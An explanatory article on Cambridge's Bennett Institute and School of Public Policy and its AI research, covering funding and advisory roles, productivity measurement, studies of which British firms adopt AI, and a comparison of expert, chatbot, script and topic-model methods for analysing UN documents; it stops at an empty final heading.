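# The Bennett Institute for Public Policy, Cambridge: its work on AI and digital governance

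## The institute, its people and its approach to productivity

The Bennett Institute for Public Policy is a research institute at the University of Cambridge that opened in April 2018. Since August 2025 it has been the research core of a new university department, the Bennett School of Public Policy. Its founding leaders are Michael Kenny, a political scientist, and Diane Coyle, an economist, and its work on artificial intelligence (AI) reflects both disciplines. That work covers which firms adopt AI, how civil servants might use it, and what laws and infrastructure a country needs for it. Much of the institute's other work is on regional inequality, the British constitution and the environment.

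The founding money came from Peter Bennett, who studied economics at Cambridge and worked in banking and hedge funds before turning to philanthropy. The university would not disclose how much he initially gave, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge launches policy institute to tackle ‘age of disruption’* (2018). Kenny became the first director. Coyle, a former Treasury economist and economics editor of *The Independent*, took up a new Bennett professorship and led the institute alongside Kenny. In the institute's founding statement, *A New Public Policy Institute for the Age of Disruption* (2018), Kenny listed digital government and the digital economy among its early themes. Kenny also rejected the assumption that hard policy problems have technical fixes, though the institute would go on to spend much of its time on technology.

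The institute's move to become a department began with a formal proposal in December 2024. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (2024) put the new gift from the Peter Bennett Foundation at £10m, with matching investment from the university. Income from the endowment can help pay the salaries of the head of department, lecturers and visiting fellows. The university announced the School publicly in March 2025, and it came into being on 1 August, with Kenny as head of department and Coyle as research director. The Rokos School of Government is a separate Cambridge faculty, which the University of Cambridge's *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Faculty* (2026) proposed the following spring. It would sit among the physical sciences and start with a gift of £130m.

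Becoming a department allowed the School to run its own degrees. It took over an existing master's course in public policy and added an MPhil in Digital Policy, which Coyle designed and directs. The MPhil combines economics, political science, computer science and law, and its first intake is scheduled for October 2026. In the University of Cambridge's *Major new policy school at Cambridge set to advance ‘good growth’* (2025), Coyle argues for the course on the grounds that the United States and China are far ahead on AI, so Britain and the EU should work on their own comparative advantages and train policymakers who understand data governance as well as they understand prompts. A PhD programme is due to follow in October 2027.

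### Who pays for the AI work

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *About the Bennett Institute of Public Policy* lists four research programmes: place, progress, productivity, and decision-making in government. The School has no dedicated AI programme, and its AI projects run across these four with funding from several separate sources.

The steadiest of these is public funding from the Economic and Social Research Council, the main British state funder of social science. The council pays for the Productivity Institute, a research organisation spread across the UK. Coyle leads the organisation's theme on knowledge capital, roughly the know-how, software and data that a firm accumulates, under a grant that runs from 2020 to 2027. The School's 2026 study of AI adoption by firms is part of this work on productivity.

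Other grants are smaller in scope and come from more varied sources. Coyle's curriculum vitae, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy as *Professor Dame Diane Coyle*, lists awards from the Nuffield Foundation and the philanthropic group Omidyar for work on the value of data; from UKRI, the state funder, for a project on the economics of responsible AI; and from the Gates Foundation for one on digital public infrastructure. It also lists a 2022 grant from Meta for a project called "Progress in the Modern Economy". Meta's main products are free to their users, and Coyle has long claimed that official statistics undercount the value of free digital services. Nothing suggests that the money shaped this claim, which she had published before 2022, but the grant is relevant to readers of the measurement papers.

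The School does some of its work with other Cambridge bodies. Coyle sits on the steering group of ai@cam, the university's cross-department AI initiative. In July 2025 ai@cam brought together more than 50 people from over 30 organisations to help the government's technology department think about "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to make its own choices about the technology. ai@cam produced the resulting policy brief, published that October, with the School and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Officials from the department's AI team received a briefing on the findings the following January.

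The AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO), which questions the description of AI as an arms race, has its own funder, the US-based MacArthur Foundation. According to the grant list in the foundation's *Cambridge In America*, it gave $500,000 in 2023 to set the project up and $600,000 in 2026 to continue it for two years, both through the university's American fundraising arm. The School names no funder on the project's page, and whether AIxGEO has other backers is not public. The project's director, Verity Harding, was Google DeepMind's first global head of public policy and founded Formation Advisory, a consultancy that advises chief executives on AI strategy, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*.

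### Coyle's posts in and around government

Coyle sits on the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, which advises ministers on how to support British industry, and is an academic adviser to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the regulator that polices monopolies and mergers. Coyle previously served on the government's Digital Competition Expert Panel in 2018–19 and held a five-year fellowship at the Office for National Statistics, which produces the figures Coyle criticises.

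Posts like these give the School direct access to people who can act on its research. By the university's own account, Coyle's work influenced the Chancellor's decision to overhaul the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging spending projects. But when the School comments on industrial strategy or competition policy, Coyle, its research director, may already have advised on the policy. She also sits on an academic advisory group at Google for 2025–26, and Google is one of the companies whose market power the CMA examines. The School discloses all these roles.

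### Productivity and the technologies that raise it

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026), Coyle gives the example of a building site, where a worker with a digger gets more done than a worker with a shovel. Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries in the mid-2000s and has mostly been weak since. This worries economists because, over long periods, labour productivity tracks living standards more closely than any other single figure.

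The hours are fairly easy to count. Output is harder, because a economy produces haircuts, cars and phone calls that only money can add together, and money changes its value. Statisticians therefore take total spending and divide it by a price index, a measure of how far prices have risen:

real output = spending ÷ price index

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

Any error in a price index causes an error in measured productivity, and the index depends on someone's judgement of how much products have improved. Suppose spending on phones and their average price both rise by 10%. If the phones are no better than before, real output has not changed. If they have improved enough to justify the higher price, the true price is flat and real output has grown by 10%.

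AI may be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can be used across the whole economy, as electricity can, and that usually brings its benefits only after other changes are made around it. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard account of this delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Factory owners who first bought electric motors used them to turn the same central shafts that steam engines had turned, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. On this view, AI should be expected to start slowly, and weak productivity figures in the early years do not settle how much it will matter.

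### What the statistics miss

Coyle argues that the figures would be misleading even if everyone were patient. According to a summary in Churchill College's *Building Evidence-Based Policy*, *The Measure of Progress* (2025) argues that economic statistics devised in the 1940s have become outdated and hinder policymakers. The digital part of the case rests on earlier papers, and free services are the simplest example. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, mostly counts things at the price people pay for them, so a service with no price adds nothing directly. If advertising pays for the service, the advertiser's spending counts as a business cost, which statisticians exclude from final output.

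An example with invented numbers shows the effect. An economy produces £100m of output in 4 million hours of work, so labour productivity is £25 an hour. In this economy, 100,000 households each pay £20 a year for a digital map service. That is £2m of output, and it takes only 20,000 hours of work because software needs few staff. Volunteers then release a free map that is just as good, every household switches, and the old company closes.

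| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a good map | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Measured output | £100m | £98m |
| Hours of paid work | 4.00m | 3.98m |
| Output per hour | £25.00 | £24.62 |

Measured output has fallen by 2% and productivity by 1.5%, but map users have the same maps and an extra £20 each. If they spend that £20 on other things, and firms produce £2m more of those things, measured output returns to £100m. Households are then £2m better off, but the statistics show no change.

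Coyle's "Do-it-yourself Digital" (2019) extends the point from free products to unpaid work. People now book their own flights and do their own banking online, tasks that travel agents and bank clerks used to do for a wage. The work has crossed the production boundary, the line statisticians draw between activity that counts as output and activity that does not, so GDP no longer includes it. With David Nguyen, Coyle has also tried to value free services by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving one up. The two repeated the exercise after the first Covid lockdown had changed people's habits, which let them check whether the answers follow real use. An obvious weakness of the method is that nobody actually pays or gives up anything.

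Data raises a different difficulty because, unlike a tonne of steel, a dataset can serve any number of users at once, and it often becomes more useful when combined with another. A bus company's live timings are worth something to the company, more to the makers of travel apps, and still more to passengers, who never pay for them. "The Value of Data" (2020), which Coyle wrote with colleagues from the institute and the Open Data Institute, concludes that a market price is therefore a poor guide to what data is worth to society. Coyle's later review with Annabel Manley (2023) compared the methods researchers use instead. The international rules for national accounts, revised in 2025, now treat data as an asset but value it mainly by what it cost to produce, which leaves out the benefit to users such as the bus passengers.

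### How much of the slowdown is a measurement error?

The American economist Chad Syverson tested whether such measurement problems explain why productivity growth slowed just as digital services spread. In "Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown" (2017), he presented four pieces of evidence against the idea. First, the slowdown occurred in dozens of countries and was no worse in those that made or used more digital technology. Second, the missing output in the United States came to $3 trillion or more a year, far above the existing estimates of what consumers gained from the internet. Third, for measurement error to account for even a modest part of that missing output, the digital industries would have to have grown at several times the recorded rate. Finally, if workers were being paid to make things that firms then gave away, national income should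 have risen above national output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown began, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

The second count has held up least well. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) found by survey that the median American would want about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Multiplied across the population, that is far more than any of the earlier estimates. But the figure measures the whole benefit to the user, which GDP has never done for any good, including tap water, whose value by this measure would be even higher. The comparison between countries is harder to rebut. If digital mismeasurement were the main cause, the most digital economies should show the largest apparent slowdown, and they do not.

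So the slowdown looks mostly real, and Coyle's research does not depend on denying it. Her 2023 paper with Jen-Chung Mei tries to explain the British slowdown by identifying the industries behind it. Syverson's tests do not rule out the narrower claim that official figures measure the value of digital services poorly, and that ministers who rely on them can misjudge where value is being created.

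Syverson accepts a version of the problem for general-purpose technologies. In "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), he, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock argued that firms adopting such a technology spend heavily at first on retraining and reorganisation. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but not the asset it creates, so measured productivity is too low early on and too high later, when the asset starts to raise output.

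Coyle (2026) returns to these hidden assets in her latest paper, *The business of business is relationships*, arguing that generative AI is changing the value of intangibles, a firm's non-physical assets, in ways that current definitions cannot capture. She distinguishes transferable knowledge from the unwritten knowledge in a firm's dealings with employees, suppliers and customers. She expects the unwritten kind to remain the lasting source of advantage as firms adopt AI, since competitors can subscribe to the same model.

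The School has also begun to question the growth forecasts. Its blog post *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) examines scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. By comparison, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. The post argues that such studies estimate how much more an economy could produce with AI but seldom examine what people would want the extra output for.

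## Which firms adopt AI: evidence from surveys and company records

If a new technology benefits a firm only once the firm has reorganised around it, well-run firms should be the first to adopt it. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on British firms in *More than just plug and play*. They measured organisational capital, meaning how a firm runs itself, with a survey score for management practices. They concluded that better-managed firms were more likely to use AI, but that the same practices made no difference to whether a firm used robots or specialised software. The evidence for the link with AI is fairly strong as a correlation. The evidence for the contrast with other technologies is weaker, because the result depends on which firms the researchers compare.

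### The survey and the model

The data come from the Management and Expectations Survey, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs every three years. It covers firms with at least ten employees and leaves out farming, finance and the public sector. Firms answer questions about how they deal with problems, which performance indicators they track, how they set targets, and how they train and promote staff. Each firm then gets a score between 0 and 1. A firm near 0 ignores problems, sets no targets and promotes people for reasons other than merit.

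The 2023 wave was the first to ask about AI. It went to more than 53,000 businesses, and 27% replied. Coyle and colleagues linked the answers to the same firms' management scores from 2020, which gave them 7,525 firms, but their main analysis uses only two of the five possible answers about AI.

| Answer about AI in 2023 | Share of linked firms | Role in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 50.0% | Left out |
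| Applicable, but not tested or used | 18.5% | Non-users |
| Tested but not used | 9.2% | Left out |
| Used in processes or methods | 8.6% | Users |
| Don't know | 13.6% | Left out |

Incomplete answers reduced the sample further, to 1,292 firms, about a third of which use AI. Nationally, 9% of firms used AI in 2023, according to ONS (2025).

The researchers fitted a linear probability model, which treats the chance that a firm uses AI as a sum of separate contributions:

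AIᵢ = β₀ + β₁Mᵢ + β₂Xᵢ + sizeᵢ + industryᵢ + ageᵢ + regionᵢ + εᵢ

Here AIᵢ is 1 if firm i used AI in 2023 and 0 if not. Mᵢ is the firm's management score in 2020, and Xᵢ is its labour productivity that year and, in one version, whether it has a foreign owner. The next four terms adjust for the firm's size band, industry, age band and region, and εᵢ is the variation the model does not explain. The main coefficient, β₁, is the difference in the probability of using AI between a firm scoring 1 and a firm scoring 0 that are alike in the other respects.

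### How much management matters

The estimate of β₁ is between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on the controls. Hardly any firm scores 0 or 1, so a more useful comparison is between firms one standard deviation apart, which in this sample is 0.163 points:

0.163 × 0.267 ≈ 0.044

A firm with a score one standard deviation higher was about 4.4 percentage points more likely to use AI, a modest difference in a sample where about 32% did. Firms that used AI had scored 0.610 on average in 2020, compared with 0.586 for those that didn't.

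The model explains only about 2% of the variation in AI use. Low figures are common when the outcome is yes or no, and they do not mean that β₁ is wrong. But someone who knew a firm's management score, size, industry, age and region would be little better than chance at guessing whether it used AI.

Coyle and colleagues then ran the model on each of the four parts of the score separately. The coefficient was 0.219 for performance indicators and 0.165 for targets, while the other two parts had smaller effects that could be due to chance. They argue that AI projects cut across departments, and that indicators give those departments a shared way to judge whether a tool is working, while targets specify who should do what by when.

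Firms that track many indicators also tend to have more data, which AI needs. To check whether this explained their results, the researchers adjusted for how many kinds of data analysis each firm did, and they write that the results still hold. That is true for targets, but the coefficient on indicators fell to 0.137 and was no longer statistically significant. When they used 2023 management scores instead, continuous improvement had the largest coefficient, though it was one of the two parts of management that had not mattered before. They suggest that by then AI use may itself have been improving some practices. Still, it is hard to be confident about which part of management matters.

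Where a firm makes its decisions may also affect whether it adopts AI. Among 574 firms with several sites, those that left decisions about new products to headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI, and the pattern was similar for robotics. Coyle and colleagues call the survey result tentative, since a franchise, for instance, might let its branches experiment for reasons unrelated to AI. An earlier study by Coyle, Jörden and Poquiz (2025), based on interviews with UK businesses, suggested a possible explanation, which is that people close to the daily work are best placed to see where AI would help. It also suggested that pressure from outside the firm drives adoption. Interviews can trace how a firm reached a decision, but they cannot establish how common such cases are.

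### Does good management cause adoption?

The researchers accept that their design cannot remove every source of bias, but they think it lends some support to a causal reading. Their main argument is that they measured management in 2020 and AI use in 2023, so later AI use cannot have raised the management scores. The argument would be stronger if the 2020 survey had asked about AI, because some of the 2023 users may already have had it when they answered that survey.

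They also matched firms with above-median management scores to lower-scoring firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity. The better-managed firms were five to ten percentage points more likely to use AI. Adjusting for the use of other technologies barely changed the main coefficient, which counts against the idea that the score only identifies firms that adopt every new technology. Neither check accounts for causes the survey didn't record, such as an ambitious owner who might introduce both regular performance reviews and an early chatbot.

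The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from a sample of 1,292 firms. Firms in the same industry face similar conditions, so the researchers clustered their standard errors by industry. The paper lists only eight industry groups, and its significance markings are consistent with eight clusters. The researchers mark a coefficient about three times its standard error as significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, though it would easily pass the 1% test if the firms counted as independent. With so few clusters, standard errors of this kind tend to be too small. The usual remedy is a resampling method called the wild cluster bootstrap, which Coyle and colleagues do not report using.

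In the appendix, the management score also fails to distinguish firms that use AI from firms that have only tested it, with a coefficient of -0.146 and a wide margin of error. This is hard to square with the paper's title, because the score should distinguish them if the hard part of AI is putting it to work inside a firm. When the researchers group testers with users, the coefficient rises to 0.340. Good management seems to be associated with trying AI at all, but the data provide little evidence on whether it helps a firm get beyond the trial.

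### Is the effect special to AI?

Coyle and colleagues ran the same model on four other technologies to find out whether adopting AI has unusual requirements. In the main analysis they left out firms that called the technology "not applicable". In an appendix they counted those firms as non-users and got very different results.

| Technology | Users as a share of firms in the main comparison | Coefficient in the main analysis | Coefficient with "not applicable" firms counted as non-users |
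|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.263 | 0.206 |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.115 | 0.299 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.008 (not significant) | 0.299 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.023 (not significant) | 0.163 |
| Robotics | 40% | -0.018 (not significant) | 0.065 |

AI stands out in the main analysis, with a coefficient more than twice that for cloud computing. When the other firms are added back, the score predicts use of all five technologies, but more strongly for cloud computing and software than for AI. ONS also found, across all the firms in the 2023 survey, that a higher score went with greater use of every technology, and that the link was nearly twice as strong for software as for AI.

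Coyle and colleagues exclude firms that answered "not applicable" because a business with no possible use for a technology has not decided against it. This is reasonable for robots in an accountancy firm, but less convincing for AI in 2023, when the answer could also mean that nobody at the firm had looked for a use. The most common barrier firms reported to ONS that year was difficulty finding a use for AI, and finding uses is part of what good managers do. If some of the excluded firms had not looked, leaving them out removes some of the effect the study is trying to measure.

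Better management can add only a few percentage points to cloud computing use when 93% of the firms in a comparison already use it. Comparing the odds of adoption, the ratio of users to non-users, allows for this limit. On a rough calculation from the main results, a management score one standard deviation higher raises the odds of using cloud computing by about a third and the odds of using AI by about a fifth.

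Coyle and colleagues set out to test whether the coefficients are equal, but they report no such test. An approximate test based on their standard errors, assuming the estimates are independent, puts the gap between AI and cloud computing at about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The gaps between AI and the other three technologies are all above 2.5 standard errors.

Robotics provides the best evidence for the researchers' claim. Robot adoption was well below its ceiling, and the management score predicted it only weakly in both versions. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between technologies in Denmark, although firm size and digital infrastructure predicted adoption across technologies. AI adoption therefore probably does depend more on management than robot adoption does, but the evidence for a similar difference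 between AI and cloud computing or ordinary business software is weak.

The researchers raise another possible explanation, which is that AI was newer. By 2023 a firm moving to the cloud could copy its competitors and rely on experienced suppliers, while a firm trying a language model had to work things out for itself. Any technology might demand good management at that stage. Surveys from a single year cannot separate the two explanations.

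### Adoption since 2023

AI use has spread quickly since then. In *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) used a more frequent ONS survey to compare firms by size. Adoption among firms with 250 or more employees rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, while adoption among firms with fewer than 50 employees reached only 26%. Poquiz and Nguyen worry that AI will widen the gap between large and small businesses.

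More recent figures suggest that small firms still lag behind larger ones but are adopting more AI. UKTN (2026), citing ONS data, reported that 35% of firms with ten or more staff used AI by 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The share was 49% among the largest firms and 28% among those with up to nine employees. Most of this use is limited, with the average adopter having just 1.6 kinds of AI tool, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026).

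Other surveys give quite different figures. Technopolis, a consultancy working for the government, found in early 2025 that 16% of 3,500 businesses used AI. A year later Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, reported that over half of the nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms that answered a British Chambers of Commerce survey did. Some of the difference is a year's growth, and some probably reflects who answers such surveys and what they count as AI, so it is safer to compare results within one survey than between surveys.

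### Are AI users more productive?

Poquiz and Nguyen also plotted the 2023 labour productivity of AI users and non-users, and the two distributions were almost identical. This seems to contradict the plug-and-play study, in which firms that used AI averaged £268,800 per worker in 2020 and those that didn't averaged £193,500.

The two results are compatible. A few firms with very high revenue and hardly any staff can pull up an average without changing the shape of a distribution, and the users' figures had a standard deviation of £1.6m. The gap of about £75,000 between the averages is smaller than its standard error, which works out at roughly £80,000. In the regressions, productivity in 2020 did not predict AI use in the full sample. The comparisons also cover different years and different sets of firms, since the plug-and-play averages leave out every firm that thought AI did not apply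 to it.

There is also little sign yet that AI raises output. The ONS found no significant link between AI use and turnover per worker after adjusting for management and other characteristics. Coyle and colleagues summarise a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity, and most executives used it for less than two hours a week. These are managers' own estimates, and such light use would probably have little effect. Poquiz and Nguyen leave open whether the gains are delayed, hard to detect in company data, or absent.

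### Management support or subsidies

Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses* that public programmes may get better returns by helping firms to make decisions with data than by offering "blanket subsidies". The full paper also recommends training that focuses on indicators and targets, and suggests that tax incentives may suit robotics better, since head office can judge a robot on its cost.

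The ONS survey partly supports this. In 2023, 39% of firms named difficulty finding a use for AI as a barrier to adopting it, against 21% for cost and 16% for skills. Better-managed firms were also more likely to carry out their plans to adopt AI. Among firms that expected to adopt it in 2024, 48% of those in the top tenth for management had done so when ONS asked again, compared with 17% in the second-lowest tenth. In *Aligning Resources for Productivity*, O’Mahony and van Ark (2026) reviewed about 80 papers and concluded that support for digital adoption achieves little without matching changes inside the firm. The same research council grant funded their review and the plug-and-play study, so the two are not fully independent.

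But these studies did not test subsidies or training courses, so they cannot show which would work better. Even if the whole association between management and adoption is causal, raising a firm's management score by one standard deviation, which is a large improvement, would add only 4.4 percentage points to its chance of using AI. Adoption nearly tripled in under three years, and management is unlikely to have improved fast enough to explain that. Cheaper and easier tools are a more plausible cause. Poor management may be limiting how well firms use AI, which would matter more for productivity, but the survey measures only whether they use it.

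Reaching the firms that need help is also a problem. According to the ONS, only 13% of firms that had acted to improve their management had joined a government training programme.

### The companies that make AI

Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026) studied the supply side in *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, assembling a list of 4,392 British companies and universities that develop AI. They started from a public directory, used software that reads company websites to find newer firms, and checked the results against LinkedIn and Companies House, the official company register. London had 41.3% of the organisations still active at the end of 2024.

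The researchers also studied what predicts a company's revenue. Small companies need not publish a profit and loss account, so the researchers had complete figures for only 451 firms, about a tenth of the list and presumably the more established ones. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and then estimated how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. The number of employees accounted for 75% of the contribution to predicted revenue, which is unsurprising because bigger firms sell more.

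A "keyword score", which adds up the distinctive AI terms on a company's website, accounted for 84% of what helped the model predict revenue per employee. Ashraf and colleagues treat this score as a measure of technical specialisation, but they also describe a high score as a sign of a broader range of AI skills, which is close to the opposite. A long list of terms might equally reflect good marketing. The method also only identifies what helps the model predict, which may not be what makes a company succeed.

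The local features that Ashraf and colleagues examined, such as population density and the share of residents with A-level-equivalent qualifications, can account for at most 17% of the contribution to predicted revenue. They nevertheless recommend at least three new AI "superclusters" outside London, giving Cambridge, Manchester and Bristol as examples. The concentration in London is a reason to consider the idea, but the revenue model provides little evidence that it would work.

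Some of the paper's revenue figures are inconsistent. It gives average revenue of £33.9m for 33 financial services firms, a total of over £1.1bn, but lifetime revenue of only £284.7m for all the sampled firms. One possible cause is a mix-up between pounds and thousands of pounds.

The forecasts for 2030 have a similar problem, because the researchers used separate models for quantities that should add up. They forecast a total of 4,651 AI companies and universities, including those that have closed, with 4,410 still active. That implies 241 closures by 2030, but their data already show 478 by 2024. They also forecast a closure rate of 2.2% for 2030, but the 316 closures they forecast for that year would be about 7% of the active total.

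The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* had already counted 5,862 AI companies, more than Ashraf and colleagues expect by 2030. It includes businesses that sell AI alongside other products, and its count had risen 58% in a year, partly because more of these businesses qualified. Because the count depends so heavily on the definition of an AI company, the forecast that growth will soon level off deserves little weight.

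## AI inside government: four ways of reading the same 63 documents

In the month it opened, the institute began writing about how governments buy and use AI. Its early work was on govtech, the technology that private companies, often start-ups, sell to the state. The British government had recently set up a £20m fund for such companies. In *Governing Govtech*, Tanya Filer (2018), who led the institute's Digital State project, asked who should oversee them, and pointed out that a company's first duty is to its owners. She worried that criticism of the technology giants was drawing attention away from small suppliers, which would handle citizens' data from their first day, and suggested an independent body to govern or advise the sector.

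Two months later the institute asked a panel of outside experts what part companies should play in government AI. In *Developing AI for Government* (2018), Danny Buerkli of the Centre for Public Impact argued that governing involves value judgements, and that anyone who automates a decision has to write those judgements into code. Buerkli's example was COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly flagged black people twice as often as white people. The company's data scientists had not realised they were building in a particular idea of fairness, and the judges who used the scores were barely aware of it.

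In the guide *Thinking about GovTech*, Filer (2019) draws on interviews with more than 60 policymakers, entrepreneurs and investors. Filer recommends that governments make accountability a condition of selling to the state, and asks whether officials have the skills and authority to inspect the code they buy.

By 2025 an official could use AI by pasting a document into a chatbot, without buying a special system. That April, Coyle wrote about a council that claimed to have cut administrative time in adult social care by 44%, but she warned that spreading such pilots across the public sector would be hard. The School's most detailed study of AI in government compares four ways of doing one routine task, reading policy documents. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) summarises the results, which are published in full in the journal *Data & Policy*. Turobov and Coyle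 conclude that no technical test can determine which method a department should use, and that a person has to make the choice and answer for it.

### The assistant that came first

The task was thematic analysis, a standard way of making sense of a large body of text. An analyst labels meaningful passages with short descriptions called codes, each covering one topic, then groups the codes into themes that express something several codes share. The work is slow, and two careful analysts can find different themes in the same documents.

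Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024), in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, tried giving the coding to a model and keeping the themes for themselves. They built a custom version of ChatGPT for AIxGEO, the project behind Turobov, Coyle and Harding's *Moving beyond competition* (2026), a report that covers how the UN, NATO and other international bodies describe AI. They supplied the assistant with three published texts on thematic analysis and a written protocol with three steps:

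1. List the codes in a document, each with a direct quotation.
2. Group the codes into clusters.
3. Search the document again for passages about AI, since many of the documents were mainly about something else.

They tested the assistant on 63 UN policy documents and press releases on AI, dating from 2017 to March 2024, and it produced more than 700 codes. For example, it assigned the code "AI and Sovereignty" to a passage from a letter in which China urged countries that supply AI products to respect the sovereignty of those that receive them.

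Turobov and colleagues noticed an error about once every 15 to 20 documents, or three or four in the whole set. Sometimes the assistant invented a quotation based on its own summary of the text, and sometimes it gave a passage the wrong code. They do not report how many of the codes they checked, so the true rate may be higher. One quotation in their published sample, from the record of a 2023 committee meeting, begins with the statement that AI's role in climate action "was mentioned". This reads more like a summary than an extract, but it may be genuine, because UN meeting records are themselves partly summaries.

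As a further check, they ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on the documents from 2019 and 2021. It might return "system, military, human, application, weapon", and a researcher then decides what the group is about. The six topics for each year broadly matched the subjects of the assistant's codes. This suggests that the assistant had not missed a major subject, but it is little evidence that individual codes were right.

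In late April 2024, while the researchers were working on NATO documents, the assistant stopped giving direct quotations. They tried more than ten rewritten versions of it, but these produced only paraphrases. They blamed a change of policy at OpenAI, although part of their evidence was ChatGPT's own explanation, and a chatbot is not a reliable source on its maker's policies. Whatever the cause, an outside company's product had changed mid-project, and the researchers could not reverse the change.

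### The four methods

In the 2026 study, Turobov and Coyle returned to a set of 63 English-language UN documents covering the same years. Five experts analysed them by hand, and these readings served as the standard for depth. The second method was the custom assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and followed the written protocol. The third was a short script that sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions and saved the answers in a spreadsheet. The fourth was a topic model, this time run on the whole set.

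| | Assistant | Script | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 713 | 473 | None |
| Codes per document | 11.3 | 7.5 | None |
| Themes or topics | 12 themes | 57 themes, merged into 9 | 14 rough topics |
| Quotations to check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends documents to an outside company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main human work | Checking codes and building themes | Writing instructions and merging themes | Interpreting the topics |

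All four methods found the same main subjects, including human rights, security and sustainable development. The experts also noticed implied relationships and unstated assumptions that the models missed. Turobov and Coyle thought the assistant best balanced depth and coverage, and analysts could use it without programming. But it produced some spurious output, followed instructions inconsistently and could not process very long documents, so someone had to check its work throughout. The topic model was cheap and needed little supervision, but it provided no quotations to support its topics, so they recommend it only for a first overview.

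### How 57 themes became nine

The script was the most automated of the methods that used a language model, but its results depended heavily on a human decision. It sent each document to the model separately, so the model had no record of the names it had given to themes in other documents. The same idea could therefore appear under several names, and the raw output had 57 overlapping themes.

Turobov and Coyle needed two further rounds to reduce these to nine themes. The first merged similar themes, and the second resolved the remaining overlaps. They wrote the rules for merging, then checked the surviving themes against the codes and quotations. On average, each final theme replaced about six of the originals.

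The choice of rules can change the findings even if every code is correct. In 2019, for example, the UN Secretary-General called machines that select and kill targets without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them. An analyst could reasonably file this passage under security or human rights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of documents yields 40 codes on other security matters, 35 on human rights and 25 on autonomous weapons. Security is the larger category, by 65 codes to 35, if it includes the weapons codes, but human rights is larger, by 60 to 40, if they are filed there instead.

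| Final theme | If weapons count as security | If weapons count as human rights |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 65 codes | 40 codes |
| Human rights | 35 codes | 60 codes |

If a minister asks what the UN is most concerned about, one analyst will answer "security" and the other "human rights". Both can support their answer with accurate quotations, so checking the quotations will not settle which is better. For this reason Turobov and Coyle call writing the merging rules a form of authorship. Buerkli described the same kind of judgement in 2018, using the example of COMPAS, where neither the people who built the system nor those who used it were aware of a choice in the code.

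The same is true of the other methods. People grouped the assistant's 713 codes into 12 themes, and whoever runs a topic model usually chooses how many topics it produces. A script at least requires someone to write the rules down, which can make them easier to inspect than an expert's private judgement. But Turobov and Coyle describe only one set of merging rules, so it is unclear how much the nine themes would change under another. Giving the same 57 themes to several analysts with different rules would be an easy way to find out.

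### Who signs, and who runs the model

Turobov and Coyle recommend that each department's accountable officer, a named senior official, approve the method its analysts use. The officer should acknowledge the method's trade-offs and set a clear rule on whether documents may leave the department. Each analysis that uses a model should have its own written protocol covering the model's role, the steps, the output format and the requirement for quotations. They also want departments to pay for the people who write and test these protocols as well as for the software.

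The protocols could give analysts more influence over how their departments use AI, which many officials seem to want. Markson (2026), in *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*, reports that two-thirds of surveyed officials asked for a greater say. The figure comes from a report by the Fabian Society, a think tank, and the union for senior civil servants. The union has an obvious interest in that result.

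The most expensive recommendation concerns who runs the model. Turobov and Coyle want the centre of government to decide whether the state should host its own models, either open-source or custom-built, and adapt them to its own documents. Both the assistant and the script sent documents to a commercial provider, which is harmless with public UN texts, but many departments could not do this with confidential papers. They would be left with expert readers, who are slow, and the topic model, which gives no quotations. The proposal covers only the tools that officials use, so it is narrower than AI sovereignty as a national strategy. The trouble with quotations in 2024 gives it some support, because a department that runs its own copy of a model can decide when to change it.

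But the four-way comparison did not include a model of this kind, so it provides no evidence of how well one would do the work. Departments may not have to wait for a central decision. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes a tool for London councils that sorts consultation responses into themes and can run open models on a local computer. Turobov and Coyle write that data rules and analytical needs will conflict until the state hosts its own models, but this tool suggests that the conflict can already be avoided for at least some tasks.

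### What the comparison can support

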